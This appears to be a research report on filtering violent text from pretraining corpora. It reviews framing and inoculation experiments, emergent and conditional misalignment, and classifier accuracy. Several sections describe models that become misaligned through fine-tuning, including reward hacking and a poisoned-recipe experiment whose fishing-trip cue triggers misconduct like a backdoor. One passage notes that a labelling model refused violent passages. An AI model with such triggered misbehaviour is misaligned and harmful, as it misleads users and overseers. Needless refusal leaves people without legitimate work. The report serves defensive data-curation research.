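The effect partly persisted after the models were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with well-behaved examples.

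The blocklist in this study helped, which shows that filtering by topic can work. Adding good examples helped considerably more, and it didn't require the developer to discard 9% of the pretraining data.

The study is limited as evidence about framing because it can't separate the effect of an author's stance from the effect of what happens in the story. The documents about well-behaved AIs explained why the AI had avoided the bad option, so they mentioned misbehaviour and rejected it, but they also described different events from the documents about misbehaviour. The experiment didn't include the same story of misbehaviour told once with approval and once with condemnation. The closest equivalent for violence would be adding accounts of people who refuse to join an attack or who treat the wounded, rather than printing a condemnation around an atrocity photograph.

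Another reason for caution is that the documents described AI assistants, and the researchers told the models to answer as one. Most documents about violence describe what people do to each other, so they may have less influence on how a model itself behaves.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, came closer to testing the effect of explaining bad conduct. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode, named by an invented word, in which AIs misbehave so that researchers can study the results. One document shows an AI playing down the symptoms of a heart attack, followed by a researcher's note explaining that the AI would never do this outside the mode. They then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial, medical and sporting advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the prompt.

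The model gave reckless advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that received the same prompt but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%. The prompt alone did not reduce misalignment, so the invented word's effect must have come from the documents. Misalignment also fell when the documents were about AIs helping malicious users. These documents often described severe and sadistic harm, so this result is somewhat more relevant to violence than the code experiments.

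However, this result did not hold reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a related method failed. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting faults in a scoring system instead of doing the task) as compatible with good behaviour. When they later trained the model to reward hack, the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

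### The same words as an example or as evidence

A curator also has to consider what role the violent words play in a document. A joke that prompts more jokes on the shock site is quoted in the newspaper as evidence about the people who wrote it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast in prompts, without any training.

Researchers collected harmful answers to questions about money and extreme sports, and put eight at a time into a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One version of the prompt presented the answers as demonstrations of how the assistant replies, and the other presented the same text as excerpts from documents. The researchers followed each version with 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. With the documents, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. With the demonstrations, the rate was 30.0 percentage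 points higher for the financial material and 31.6 points higher for the sports material.

The model behaved badly only when it was given harmful content and invited to continue it. The question-and-answer format did not cause the difference. When Liu and colleagues kept that format but labelled the answers as negative examples, or as cases involving other people, the effect vanished. When they presented the answers as documents but asked the model to continue in the same style, misalignment rose from 0% to 68%. The same request had no effect when attached to harmless documents.

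The negative-example label worked in a prompt, while Enkhbayar's warnings failed in training. The two experiments differ in model, material and outcome, so they can't be compared cleanly. But their results are compatible if a model can use a label to interpret text it reads without the label controlling what it learns to write.

Liu and colleagues found the gap in Gemini and Grok, but saw no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The models they tested had already learned to distinguish a user's instructions from quoted material, whereas a base model in pretraining treats every document as something to continue. For a base model, the shock site's thread and the newspaper's article differ only in what usually comes next. The thread usually continues with another joke, while the article returns to reporting.

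### Whether framing changes conduct more than ability

These findings could both be correct if framing affects what a model is disposed to do more than what it is able to reproduce. Enkhbayar measured whether the model wrote the flawed code, and warnings barely changed that. Betley and colleagues' control measured whether misconduct spread to other subjects, which it did not when the code was requested for teaching.

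| Experiment | Where the framing stood | Trained behaviour on ordinary requests | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar, warned code | In the text the model learned to write | 76.7%, against 83.3% without warnings | Not measured |
| Teaching control, retested by Tan and colleagues | In the user's request | Insecure code at a similar rate | None on standard questions |
| Tan and colleagues, "malicious" instruction | In an instruction before the request | Insecure code continued | Much lower |
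| Wichers and colleagues, Reddit replies | In the user's request | Less harassment | No significant change in obeying harmful requests |
| O'Brien and colleagues, special mode | In an instruction that earlier documents had explained | 21%, against 49% | 17%, against 41% |

The second and third rows support the idea. When Tan and colleagues retested models trained on the teaching version, those models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the plain version. The teaching request had only kept that habit from spreading to other behavior.

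The last two rows fit less well, because there the framing also reduced the behaviour shown in the training examples. In the Reddit experiment, the inoculated model scored lower for harassment when the researchers asked it to be mean, so framing may have weakened its ability to write abuse, or at least its willingness. But two of the six models in Wichers and colleagues' experiments became more willing to misbehave on request. It is therefore too simple to say that framing changes conduct and leaves ability untouched.

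The results fit better with the view that framing ties a behaviour to a context. An inoculated model associates malice with an instruction that nobody gives it in normal use, so the malice seldom appears. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning as part of its answer, so it supplied the context itself every time. This explanation comes from comparing the experiments, and no single experiment has confirmed it. If it is right, the behaviour should return when the context does, and researchers have tested that.

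When Tan and colleagues gave the models from the teaching control the one-line prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", some broad misalignment returned, although the prompt contains no harmful request and had no such effect on the original model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version showed significant misalignment when their questions included cues from the training prompts. They also found that an instruction resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct even if it meant the opposite.

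Another of their experiments resembles training on a corpus with one bad source. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were seafood recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A model trained on text from a shock site could similarly show none of the site's cruelty in most conversations but reproduce it when a user's slang resembled the forum's.

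If the same holds for violent text, how much a condemnation helps depends on the material it surrounds. It may keep quoted jokes from affecting how a model talks about injured people in general, though a user could still get the model to repeat the jokes. It helps much less when the document explains how to build a weapon, because the model is dangerous if it can repeat the explanation at all.

### Questions to ask of a document

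These experiments suggest five questions a curator can ask about an item like the newspaper's story on the shock site. The questions are extrapolated from other kinds of harm, and a curator should treat the answers as reasons to look more closely.

1. What would remain if someone deleted the framing? The story would still contain five complete jokes. Had the reporter written only that users mocked the baker's arm, there would be nothing to reproduce. Enkhbayar's model wrote far less insecure code after reading prose about flaws than after seeing warned examples, so the curator might keep the story and paraphrase the quotations, a mild form of the rewriting that a later section covers.

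2. Does the framing come before the violent passage? An introduction can affect how the model predicts the jokes, while a rebuke in the final paragraph can affect only what it expects to come after them.

3. Does the framing identify what is wrong? "Users posted these to humiliate an injured man" describes the behaviour. "Warning: graphic content" could appear above a surgical photograph or an execution video, and a curator should give it little weight as evidence of stance.

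4. Does anything on the page invite more of the same? A quotation followed by analysis presents the joke as evidence. If readers have added their own jokes underneath, the comments turn it into an example to follow, and the curator should judge them separately from the article.

5. Will the framing still be there when the model trains on the text? Software that extracts text from web pages may drop a banner or an editor's note. Training also cuts long documents into pieces. Tice and colleagues' models processed 2,048 tokens at a time for most of pretraining, or roughly 1,500 English words, so a condemnation at the top of a 5,000-word article would be out of view by the time the model reached jokes quoted near the end. The curator therefore has to check the framing in the pieces the model will receive, as well as on the original page.

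## Sorting text: separating reports of violence from promotion of it

A curator can ask those five questions about one newspaper story, but a web corpus holds billions of pages, so software has to do most of the sorting. For each page about violence, the software must estimate whether the page promotes the violence, as opposed to describing or condemning it.

Developers can try to separate reports of violence from promotion of it with a word blocklist, a toxicity classifier or a language model given written instructions. Outsiders know little about which of these the largest developers use. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found no mention of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

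### Word blocklists

Google filtered its web corpus C4 using a public list of obscene words known as the Shutterstock list. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked web sentences that named people against this list and Hatebase, a list of slurs. The five most common matches on the Shutterstock list were all sexual or vulgar, such as "porn" and "nude". The top five on Hatebase were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". None of the ten is a word for injury or killing. Hatebase also matches harmless text, such as a historian's sentence about a slave or a biography that says whom a politician was married to.

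Blocklists like these seem to do little about praise for violence. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated that harmful sexual content made up 2.2% of pages in raw Common Crawl and 0.5% in C4. The estimated share of pages promoting hate or violence did not fall, at 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in C4. That small difference may be noise, and C4's makers also applied other filters.

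In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the Shutterstock list also deleted a larger share of the mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%). Across the lists and classifiers they tried, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. They didn't study crime reports, but a list of this kind could remove a court report of a rape, which has to use sexual vocabulary, and keep a boast about a beating that uses none.

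Some developers filter for well-written text and hope that this also removes harmful text. One such filter, trained to prefer pages like those in OpenWebText, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged, so the flagged sentences' share of the text rose by about a quarter. The hypothetical word filter at the start of this report raised the share of mockery in the same way.

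### Toxicity classifiers and quoted hate

A toxicity classifier scores a passage using patterns learned from labelled examples, so it can let through a phrase like "married to". The choice of classifier heavily affects which text is removed. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Google's Perspective service flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

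Rudeness is also a poor guide to whether a text reports violence or promotes it. A calm essay arguing that the shelled market was a fair target may contain no rude words, while a survivor's account of the shelling may be full of swearing.

Quotation causes further errors. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and someone who repeats a slur to object to it is only mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether systems could make this distinction, using hateful statements paired with rebuttals written by experts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, given a definition of hate speech, wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. These results favour a language model for this work, though the samples were small, with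 margins of error of roughly 5 to 10 points on each rate, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each reply used or mentioned the hateful language, and it was wrong about 20% of them. It flagged 15.8% of the replies to hate and misinformation as harmful when it had misjudged use and mention, compared with 4.5% when it had judged them correctly. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors, so a curator has good reason to write a rule about quotation.

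### Writing the labelling rules

Mendu and colleagues label each page safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm, one of which is hate and violence. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm, a topical page discusses it neutrally or critically, and a toxic page promotes it. In the hate and violence category, an encyclopaedia's history of American riots is topical, and a page endorsing terrorism is toxic. A topic filter needlessly removes topical pages.

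Their definition of toxic covers the promotion of racial or ethnic hatred, the endorsement of terrorism, and targeted harassment. The joke about the baker's arm doesn't clearly fit any of these, because it mocks one injured man without calling for more attacks or insulting his ethnicity. A developer worried about shock sites would have to add mockery of victims to the rules, and existing figures for toxic pages may not include it. The category also combines hate speech with physical violence, so results for it don't apply to violence alone.

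The rules need a separate field for quoted material because a model can still learn quoted words when the page condemns them, as the experiments on insecure code suggest. The curator needs to know both the page's stance and whether it reproduces someone else's promotion of violence. The table applies the three labels, with mockery added, to invented pages.

| Page | Label | Quotes promotion or mockery? |
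|---|---|---|
| A court report of a stabbing | Topical | No |
| A news story that prints five of the shock site's jokes and condemns them | Topical | Yes |
| The shock-site thread where users posted the jokes | Toxic | No |
| A calm essay arguing that the market deserved shelling | Toxic | No |
| A recipe for bread | Safe | No |

Graphic detail is harder to judge. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) describes how a DeepMind team filtered questions based on news articles for a dataset. The team's definition of a threat included unnecessarily graphic reporting of a violent incident. Under that definition, annotators have to decide how much detail a report needs, and a surgeon and a newspaper reader will probably disagree. Recording graphic detail separately from stance would be safer, because a surgical case report can be very graphic without promoting violence.

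### Labelling a sample

People then label some pages by hand to test the rules and, later, the software. A random sample would be wasteful because, if 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence, 491 random pages would include only one or two of them.

Mendu and colleagues took a million random pages from Common Crawl and prompted GPT-4o to find anything even remotely connected with the five harms, which left about 50,000 candidates. They sampled across topics within each harm and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists, each with over five years' experience, labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

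They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The specialists reached 0.77, so they disagreed 23% as much as chance would predict. That is good for a subjective task, though a little below the 0.8 that researchers often ask for. The score covers all five harms together, so agreement on violence alone could be lower.

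The sample contained 59 topical and 43 toxic pages for hate and violence. Forty-three pages are too few to measure recall precisely. If software finds 26 of the toxic pages, its measured recall is about 60%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

The selection method may also make recall look too high, because any subtle propaganda that the broad prompt missed among the million pages had almost no chance of entering the test. In an earlier check, the prompt had flagged all of about 200 harmful pages, but the team had collected those pages through search engines, which probably favours obvious cases.

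### From a long prompt to a small classifier

Mendu and colleagues then wrote a more precise prompt for GPT-4o, with guidelines for distinguishing discussion of a harm from promotion of it, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4o did better than Perspective across the five harms, but hate and violence was one of its weaker categories.

| Tool | Harms covered | Scored against | Precision | Recall |
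|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | All five | Specialists' labels | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Prompt on GPT-4o | All five | Specialists' labels | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Prompt on GPT-4o | Hate and violence | Specialists' labels | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| HarmFormer | All five | The prompt's labels | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer | Hate and violence | The prompt's labels | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The prompt's scores may be somewhat too high, because the team describe refining it to improve its results on the evaluation set, though they also mention a separate development set. The prompt also worked poorly with other models. Recall across all harms fell to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B. A curator who changes the model therefore has to test the prompt again, even if the new model is generally stronger.

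Running a large model on every page of a web corpus is expensive, so the team used the prompt to label three million pages and trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on roughly 250,000 of them. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and rates each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms. It takes in 1,024 tokens at a time, perhaps 750 English words, so a developer would have to split a long article to include its last paragraphs or the comments underneath.

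HarmFormer's scores measure how well it reproduces the prompt's labels, including the wrong ones. Nobody has reported how well it matches the specialists on violence. Suppose the specialists would call 100 pages toxic. The prompt finds about 61 of them. If HarmFormer finds 44% of those 61, it catches 27, plus any it flags among the 39 the prompt missed. Its real recall on promotion of hate and violence could therefore be well below the 0.44 in the table.

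HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84 on a public OpenAI test of short, human-labeled texts. The test combines sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, so it doesn't show whether HarmFormer handles violent web pages any better.

### How much violent text promotes violence

The three million pages came in equal parts from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web corpus. The prompt's labels give an estimate of how common each kind of page is.

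| Corpus | Discusses hate or violence (topical) | Promotes it (toxic) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6 to 1 |
| C4 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 9 to 1 |
| FineWeb | 3.5% | 0.3% | 12 to 1 |

The ratios are approximate because of rounding, and FineWeb's could be anywhere between 10:1 and 14:1. The labels also come from the prompt, so they include the errors described above and depend on a definition of toxic that may leave out mockery.

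Even so, topical pages far outnumber toxic ones in all three corpora, and the margin is larger in the filtered corpora that developers prefer. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of sites, since FineWeb and C4 contain more news, health and legal pages, while raw Common Crawl contains more shopping pages. A topic filter therefore removes the most useful text from a corpus whose makers have already selected for informative writing.

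### One million pages, worked through

If the percentages are exact, a million FineWeb pages would include 35,000 that discuss hate or violence without promoting it, 3,000 that promote it, and 962,000 that do neither. A perfect topic filter would remove 38,000 pages to catch the 3,000 that promote it, a precision of about 8%.

A stance classifier should do better, but we have to assume its error rates. We assume that it catches 61% of the promoting pages, as the prompt did in testing, and that it never flags an unrelated page. We can estimate its false-alarm rate on topical pages from the same test. The prompt made about 26 correct detections with a precision of 0.73, so it wrongly flagged about 10 pages. If all of them were among the 59 topical pages, it wrongly flagged about 16% of those.

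Of the million pages, this classifier would correctly flag 1,830 and wrongly flag 5,600. Its precision would be about 25%, compared with 73% in the test at the same error rates.

The reason is that precision depends on how common the target is. Let π be the share of violent pages that promote violence, r the recall, and f the share of discussing pages wrongly flagged. Then

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

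In the test set, 43 of 102 violent pages were toxic, so π was 0.42. In FineWeb it is 3,000 out of 38,000, or 0.08. The classifier is no worse at judging any single page, but for every page that promotes violence, FineWeb has about twelve that only discuss it and could be wrongly flagged, compared with 1.4 in the test set. A balanced test set is useful for estimating r and f, but the developer then has to recalculate precision using the corpus's own π.

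The 16% false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary pages. In FineWeb, the prompt labelled only 3,000 pages per million as promoting hate or violence, but a 16% rate would have produced 5,600 wrong labels per million. The topical pages in the test set were presumably harder to label than average. The table therefore also includes a rate of 4%.

| Filter | Promoting pages removed | Discussing pages removed | Precision |
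|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect topic filter | 3,000 | 35,000 | 8% |
| Stance classifier, 16% false alarms | 1,830 | 5,600 | 25% |
| Stance classifier, 4% false alarms | 1,830 | 1,400 | 57% |

Mistakes on unrelated pages also matter, because there are so many of these pages. If the classifier in the last row also flagged one unrelated page in a thousand, it would wrongly remove another 962 pages and its precision would fall to 44%.

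The topic filter's one advantage is that it catches every promoting page, but a real filter would miss some. If it missed a tenth of the violent pages of each kind, it would leave 300 promoting pages and 3,500 discussing ones. Promotion would still make up about 8% of the violent text, as it did before filtering. The stance classifier with 4% false alarms would leave 1,170 promoting pages and 33,600 discussing ones, so promotion would make up 3.4%.

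Which result is better depends on the harm. For instructions on making a weapon, the number of surviving copies may matter most, which favours the topic filter. For the tone a model associates with injury, the mixture formula suggests that the share matters more. The stance classifier more than halves that share while keeping most of the reporting.

### Setting a threshold

A classifier that gives scores lets the developer choose a threshold, trading recall against false alarms. Liška and colleagues set their thresholds by reading examples. They sorted questions by Perspective score into bands 0.05 wide, and two annotators judged 50 questions from each band. Starting from the highest scores, the team removed bands until they reached two in a row with fewer than 30% toxic questions. They also removed the first of those two bands and kept everything below it.

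The team set a separate threshold for each of six kinds of toxicity. The threshold for threats was the highest, at 0.90, while the threshold for severe toxicity was 0.55. By the team's rule, fewer than 30% of the questions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 for threat were toxic. The false positives they list include "shoot" and "death", words that are hard to avoid in news reports. Using 0.55 for every score would have removed many harmless questions about violent events.

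The filter removed 0.57% of the questions, and the team estimated that 0.5% of the rest were still toxic. Even if every removed question was toxic, the filter caught only about half of the toxic questions. The 0.5% estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 1,000, which would have included only about five toxic questions. But the team checked what the filter let through, which many developers don't do.

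A single threshold for the whole corpus is also hard to justify. Suppose one in a thousand of a newspaper's violent pages promotes violence, while half of a shock forum's do. A classifier with 61% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 94% on the forum and 1.5% on the newspaper. Nearly everything it removed from the newspaper would be legitimate reporting. A developer who has recorded each page's source can set a much higher threshold for the newspaper or send its flagged pages to human reviewers.

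### Inspecting the errors

After setting a threshold, the developer reads a sample of the mistakes and looks for patterns. Mendu and colleagues found that many came from pages they call reporting pages, which relate an incident or a hateful statement without justifying it. They attribute the prompt's weaker results on hate and violence, and most of HarmFormer's false positives, to these pages. HarmFormer learned some of this confusion from the prompt's labels.

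This is a serious weakness for violent material, because the main purpose of a stance classifier is to keep reporting pages in the data. The best remedy is to collect such pages, have people label them, and add them to the prompt's examples and the classifier's training data. Gligorić and colleagues' results make it plausible that this would help, but nobody has shown how much it would raise precision on violent news. HarmFormer was also trained only on recent English web pages, so its results may not apply to other languages or to the historical documents discussed in the next section.

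The sample of errors should include pages that the filter passed. If reviewers read only flagged pages, they will find the condemned jokes that the classifier wrongly removed but miss the polite essay in favour of the shelling.

### An audit of seven filters and guardrails

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that removing toxic text from training data marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) reports a broader audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while people use an AI system. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts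 from banned Reddit communities.

The researchers ran all seven filters and guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. Two linguistics undergraduates then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged.

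The filters' precision of 11.5% on this sample is not a reliable estimate of their overall precision, because the researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the tools disagreed. These are likely to be the hardest cases. The students might have agreed with the tools on sentences where every tool agreed.

The students also disagreed with each other on about 15% of the sentences, a larger share than the 11.5% of filter-flagged sentences marked for removal. Because both kept most sentences, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, compared with the actual 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, was a modest 0.46. The researchers call the annotation a first pass, but it points in the same direction as the audit of a safety classifier described in the first section.

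The flagging rates varied considerably by group.

| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Not every tool showed the pattern. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and Dolma's classifier flagged both at similar rates. The most extreme figures were for Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning the region, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. With rates that high, some repetitive kind of page, perhaps adult advertising, probably dominated the sample, but Stranisci and colleagues don't report checking for this.

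These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't mean that the Shutterstock list would remove three quarters of all web sentences about transgender people. The restriction can also distort comparisons between groups. If the other filters rarely flag sentences about a group, the Shutterstock list will account for a larger share of that group's flagged sentences, even if it flags the group no more often overall. The finding about women is more reliable because Stranisci and Hardmeier calculated their removal rates from all the sentences that named people.

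Uneven removal can also strengthen a model's association between a group and violence, as in the newspaper example in the section on sources. A developer can check for this by comparing how many peaceful and violent mentions of each group the filter removes.

The audit also found filtering errors that a curator of medical text would want to catch. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin from a wart to reveal tiny blood clots, while the other three filters let it through. One of the students wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts would otherwise lose useful health information.

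## Keeping historical and medical material

Developers usually train classifiers to detect harmful text using examples from the recent web. A newspaper from 1890 and a surgeon's case report differ from those examples in vocabulary and style, so a classifier that works well on web pages can misclassify both. Developers can often replace a wrongly discarded web page with a similar one, but historical text is harder to replace because libraries have digitised only a limited amount of it.

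### How a web classifier misreads old text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and periodicals from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The researchers first tried an existing toxicity classifier trained on modern web text. It gave 0.99 out of 1 to a report of a man who killed his mother with a razor, although the reporter calls the killing a "dreadful act". It also gave 0.99 to a list of dietary rules from the Bible and 0.97 to a passage of French church-bell inscriptions.

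Violent words probably explain the first score. The researchers suspect that archaic language explains the Bible's score. They also found that the classifier tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters, such as the bell inscriptions. These examples come from the highest-scoring passages, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often. Word lists also have trouble with old text. In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

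Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, often garbles old print. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these errors make toxicity classifiers less accurate, so they corrected the text before scoring it, though some errors remained.

Correcting scanned text also helps the model trained on it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on ordinary OCR output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors, but the researchers found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts, which would be a serious fault in a record of an atrocity.

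### A scale that allows for objective mention

Arnett and colleagues took two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, ranging from American newspapers to Latin texts, and scored each passage from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Four dimensions cover prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and the fifth covers violence and abuse.

| Score | What it means for violence |
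|---|---|
| 0 | The text may mention violent acts, but does so objectively and without promoting them |
| 1 | The text suggests violent acts without doing so explicitly |
| 2 | The text clearly expresses a prejudiced belief, though not aggressively (the definition doesn't mention violence) |
| 3 | The text calls for violence against a person or group |

The most useful part of this scale is its definition of 0, which, unlike a topic filter, lets a trial report full of stabbings score the same as a text with no violence. But the researchers also include "overly graphic descriptions" in the violence dimension. This creates the same difficulty as the DeepMind team's rule on graphic reporting, because a detailed trial report could meet that definition while remaining objective.

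### Fifteen human-labelled passages and two million machine labels

Human annotators labelled only 15 passages. The researchers used these labels to refine a prompt for Llama 3.1, an openly released language model, which then labelled the two million passages. They had also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to score too low, and Claude 3 Haiku, which often scored too high and was the most likely to refuse the task. Refusals are a practical problem because a model may decline to label the most violent passages, which are the ones the curator most needs labelled.

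Fifteen passages are too few to establish that Llama's labels are reliable. Even if Llama had agreed with the annotators on all of them, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 18%, with 95% confidence. The passages also came from American newspapers, so they don't test the labels for Polish or Latin. The researchers say they couldn't afford to pay people to verify more.

The human scores are also inconsistent. The annotators gave testimony about an infant found in a yard a 1 for violence, although they noted that it "does not promote or incite violence", which should mean a 0 on their scale. They gave a 0 to a report of a shop brawl in which one man knocked out two others with a hammer, saying it contained nothing violent.

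In the researchers' classifier training set, Llama scored 36% of passages above 0 for violence, compared with 12% for religion, the next most often flagged dimension. The researchers had limited clean passages to roughly the number of flagged ones. If exactly half the set was clean, about 73% of flagged passages scored above 0 for violence.

Arnett and colleagues report that Llama and the other models they tried were very sensitive to any description of violent events. Web classifiers have the same weakness with news reports (see the previous section). The uneven human scores may have contributed to the models' sensitivity, since the researchers tuned the prompt to match those scores.

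### What Celadon's accuracy measures

Llama took almost three and a half hours to label 100,000 passages on a high-end graphics processor. So the researchers used about 640,000 of Llama's labels to train a small classifier, Celadon, which does the same work in five minutes.

On about 133,000 held-out passages, Celadon gave the same violence score as Llama 79.9% of the time. A classifier that gave every passage a 0 would have matched Llama about 64% of the time, if the test passages had the same mix of scores as the training set. Weighted accuracy, which the researchers use to offset the large number of zeros, was 74.5%. When Celadon was wrong, it was usually off by one point, and more often too low than too high.

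Like HarmFormer's scores, these figures measure agreement with the labelling model, including its mistakes. Neither model's accuracy on violent passages has been measured against human judgement, except in the comparison on the original 15.

The researchers allow for oversensitive labels in how they use the scores. They add up a passage's scores on the five dimensions and leave the passage alone if the total is 3 or less and no single score is above 2. They attach a content warning if the total is 4 to 6 or a single score is 3. They send passages with a total of 7 or more for rewriting, which a later section covers.

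A passage that scores 1 or 2 for violence and 0 for everything else therefore stays in the corpus unchanged. In the training set, 87% of the passages flagged for violence scored 1 or 2. This protects most murder reports when Llama overrates their violence, although a passage can still reach the higher totals through its other scores.

Adding up the dimension scores works better for prejudice than for violence. A text that calls for a killing scores 3 for violence, and its total can reach 7 only if it also expresses prejudice against some group. An article demanding that a named thief be hanged without trial might never reach 7. A curator mainly concerned with violence should set a separate rule for violence.

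### When a respectable source endorses violence

Old newspapers can promote violence in ways that are easy to miss, as one of the 15 passages shows. It reports that the House had voted $200 each to two men who had killed burglars, then describes a husband who struck his bride after the wedding and adds that someone should be tarred and feathered. The annotators scored it 2 for violence, because they judged that it promotes extrajudicial violence, and 1 for gender. With a total of 3, the passage would stay in the corpus without even a warning.

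The passage, like the calm essay in favour of shelling the market, contains no rude language for a toxicity classifier to detect. Editorials, sermons and parliamentary speeches can defend flogging or a massacre just as politely. The passage's source is also misleading, because a national library's newspaper collection looks like one of the safest sources a curator could choose.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-billion-token historical corpus that includes British parliamentary debates and trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The trials make up only 0.07% of the tokens but presumably a much larger share of the passages about hanging or whipping, which is the share used in the mixture formula. A trial report may condemn the thief's violence and approve of the court's, so the curator has to identify whose violence the text approves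 of rather than give it a single label for stance.

### What models trained only on old text say about punishment

Models trained only on historical text show the effects of this material on its own. Levine and colleagues warn that their model, talkie, reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive output, but they didn't measure how it writes about violence.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned old opinion-poll questions into unfinished sentences and had talkie complete them. Its completions described the death penalty for murderers as "justifiable" because murder "cannot be too severely punished", and spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse".

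These completions are weak evidence of a general tendency to favour punishment. The researchers sampled several completions for each sentence and kept those that passed quality checks, but they used only one per sentence, favouring the position talkie took most often. Many people today would also agree with both answers. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's replies during its later training, which they acknowledge makes its behaviour less true to the period. Its answers may therefore be milder than its sources.

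In an experiment from the same study, 240 people talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements. The talkie group's rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 out of 7 before the conversation to 4.66 afterwards. The GPT-5.5 group's rating barely moved, from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's answers evidently lowered people's opinion of the period, but the questions covered marriage and work as well as punishment, and the two models also differ in style and ability.

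The only evidence on war is an anecdote. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, talkie, doubts there will be a second world war. This forecast doesn't show whether talkie approves of war. Ranke-4B would allow a better test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, lists Ranke-4B as a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. A tester could ask the 1913 and 1946 versions the same questions about war and see whether the added writing from two world wars changed the answers.

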